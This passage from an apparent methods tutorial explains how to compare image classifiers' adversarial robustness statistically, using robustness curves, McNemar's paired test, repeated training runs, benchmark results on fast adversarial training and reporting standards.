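A: 0.5 + 0.5 × (55 − 50)/(55 − 20) = 0.57

B: 0.5 + 0.5 × (52 − 50)/(52 − 26) = 0.54

A's lead goes from 3 points to −6 over the same interval, so the curves cross at

0.5 + 0.5 × 3/(3 + 6) = 0.67

where both models have about 43% accuracy. A has fewer images that a very small change can break, while B has more images that withstand a fairly large one. Neither model is more robust at every limit. The medians favour A, though the gap between them is too small for 1,000 images to settle. A researcher who cares about this region should run the attack at a few more limits between 0.5 and 1, because the curves may not be straight.

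The area under each curve equals the average minimum perturbation. Joining the points with straight lines gives areas of 0.73 for A and 0.79 for B, so B is more robust by the average, although A is more robust by the median. Cinà and colleagues add that the area also depends on accuracy before the attack, so it is unsuitable for comparing models that start at different accuracies. This isn't a problem here because both models start at 100%.

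Scionis and colleagues propose another single score, based on the gap between a model's curve and the best accuracy any model in the group achieves at each limit. The score doesn't require choosing one ε, but like any single number, it can't show that two curves cross.

### Step 6: Compare the models on the same images

This example uses only images that both models classify correctly. That leaves out the harder images, as did the set of 327 images that all of Su's networks classified correctly, so robust accuracy on the full test set is also worth reporting.

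Carlini and colleagues advise comparing attacks image by image, and the same records allow a more sensitive comparison of models. At ε = 1, A keeps 200 images and B keeps 260. Suppose they divide as follows:

| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 160 | 40 |
| A wrong | 100 | 700 |

The models agree on 860 images, so only the other 140 help to rank them. If the models were equally robust, each of those 140 images would be as likely to favour A as B. The expected split would be 70 to 70, with a standard deviation of √140/2, or 5.9 images. The actual split is 40 to 100, which differs from the expected one by 30 images, or 5.1 standard deviations. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven about four times in ten million.

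This is McNemar's test. In general, if b images favour one model and c favour the other, the test statistic is

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

and an absolute value above about 2 is unlikely to be chance. The standard error of B's six-point lead is 1.2 points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 3.7 to 8.3 points. Treating the two results as if they came from separate sets of images would give a standard error of 1.9 points, because it ignores that the same images tend to be easy or hard for both models.

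The test should be run at one limit chosen beforehand, or with a stricter threshold if it is run at several. Suppose that 140 images also separate the models at ε = 0.5, with 85 favouring A and 55 favouring B. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1.4% of the time. That meets the usual 5% threshold, but not the 1.25% threshold obtained by dividing 5% among the four limits where the scores differ. The evidence that B leads at ε = 1 would be much stronger than the evidence that A leads at ε = 0.5.

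McNemar's test accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of images and assumes that the attack worked equally well on both models. The researcher can check this assumption by running a much stronger attack on A's 200 surviving images and B's 260. If the stronger attack broke 70 of the 100 images that only B had kept, 10 of the 40 that only A had kept, and no others, each model would have 30 images left that only it had kept, and B's lead would be gone.

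### Step 7: Repeat the training

For a claim about an architecture or a training method, the sample size is the number of training runs, so attacking more images can't make up for having only one run.

If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of s between runs, the difference between two averages of n runs each has a standard error of s√(2/n). With s = 1.5 points and three runs of each kind, the standard error is 1.2 points. Because three runs give only a rough estimate of s, the difference would have to be about 3.4 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. With five runs of each, 2.2 points would be enough.

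Pan and Yao (2026) ran a controlled comparison of this kind in *FastAT Benchmark*. They compared more than 20 adversarial training methods, most of them designed to save computation. Every method used the same architecture for a given dataset, the same optimiser, 100 epochs and no extra training data. They trained each network three times. The table shows three methods on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations between runs. PGD-AT is ordinary adversarial training, and SSAT and ELLE are faster methods.

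| Method | PGD, 50 iterations | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| SSAT | 51.46% ± 0.57 | 38.33% ± 1.55 |
| PGD-AT | 46.31% ± 0.10 | 44.33% ± 0.08 |
| ELLE | 47.19% ± 8.82 | 32.46% ± 25.27 |

Matching the models' training removes one source of error, but their ranking still depends on the attack. SSAT leads PGD-AT by 5 points under PGD and trails it by 6 under AutoAttack.

ELLE's results under AutoAttack are consistent with two runs near 47% and one near 3%. If the run near 3% was also the weak one under PGD, it scored about 37% there, so the gradients were probably misleading in that run but not in the other two. Researchers should check every run for gradient masking.

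Even this benchmark may not control for every training setting. Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging, which smooths the network's weights over training, to every method. Yet they list PGD-AT at 50.49% under AutoAttack with weight averaging and 44.33% without it, a difference as large as that between SSAT and PGD-AT.

The argument about fairness also applies to training recipes. Researchers can compare two architectures under a shared recipe, or tune the recipe separately for each to compare them when trained well, but the result then includes the effect of the tuning. A study with enough computing power can report both comparisons.

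### Step 8: Report every setting

A reader should be able to repeat the attack from the report alone. That requires:

- The norm, every value of ε, and the scale of the pixel values.
- The step sizes, iterations, restarts and losses that the researcher tried, and the combination that worked best on each model.
- Whether success at any step counts, and the numerical precision.
- The test images, and how the rates treat images that a model got wrong before the attack.
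- The number of training runs and the spread between them.
- The computing time for each model, which lets readers judge the attacker's effort.

Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of different, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones. They also ask researchers to release the exact models they tested, which Kannan and colleagues did not do for their main ImageNet result.

Publishing the smallest successful change for each image is also useful because anyone with a new attack can run it on the surviving images, update both curves and repeat the paired test without starting again.
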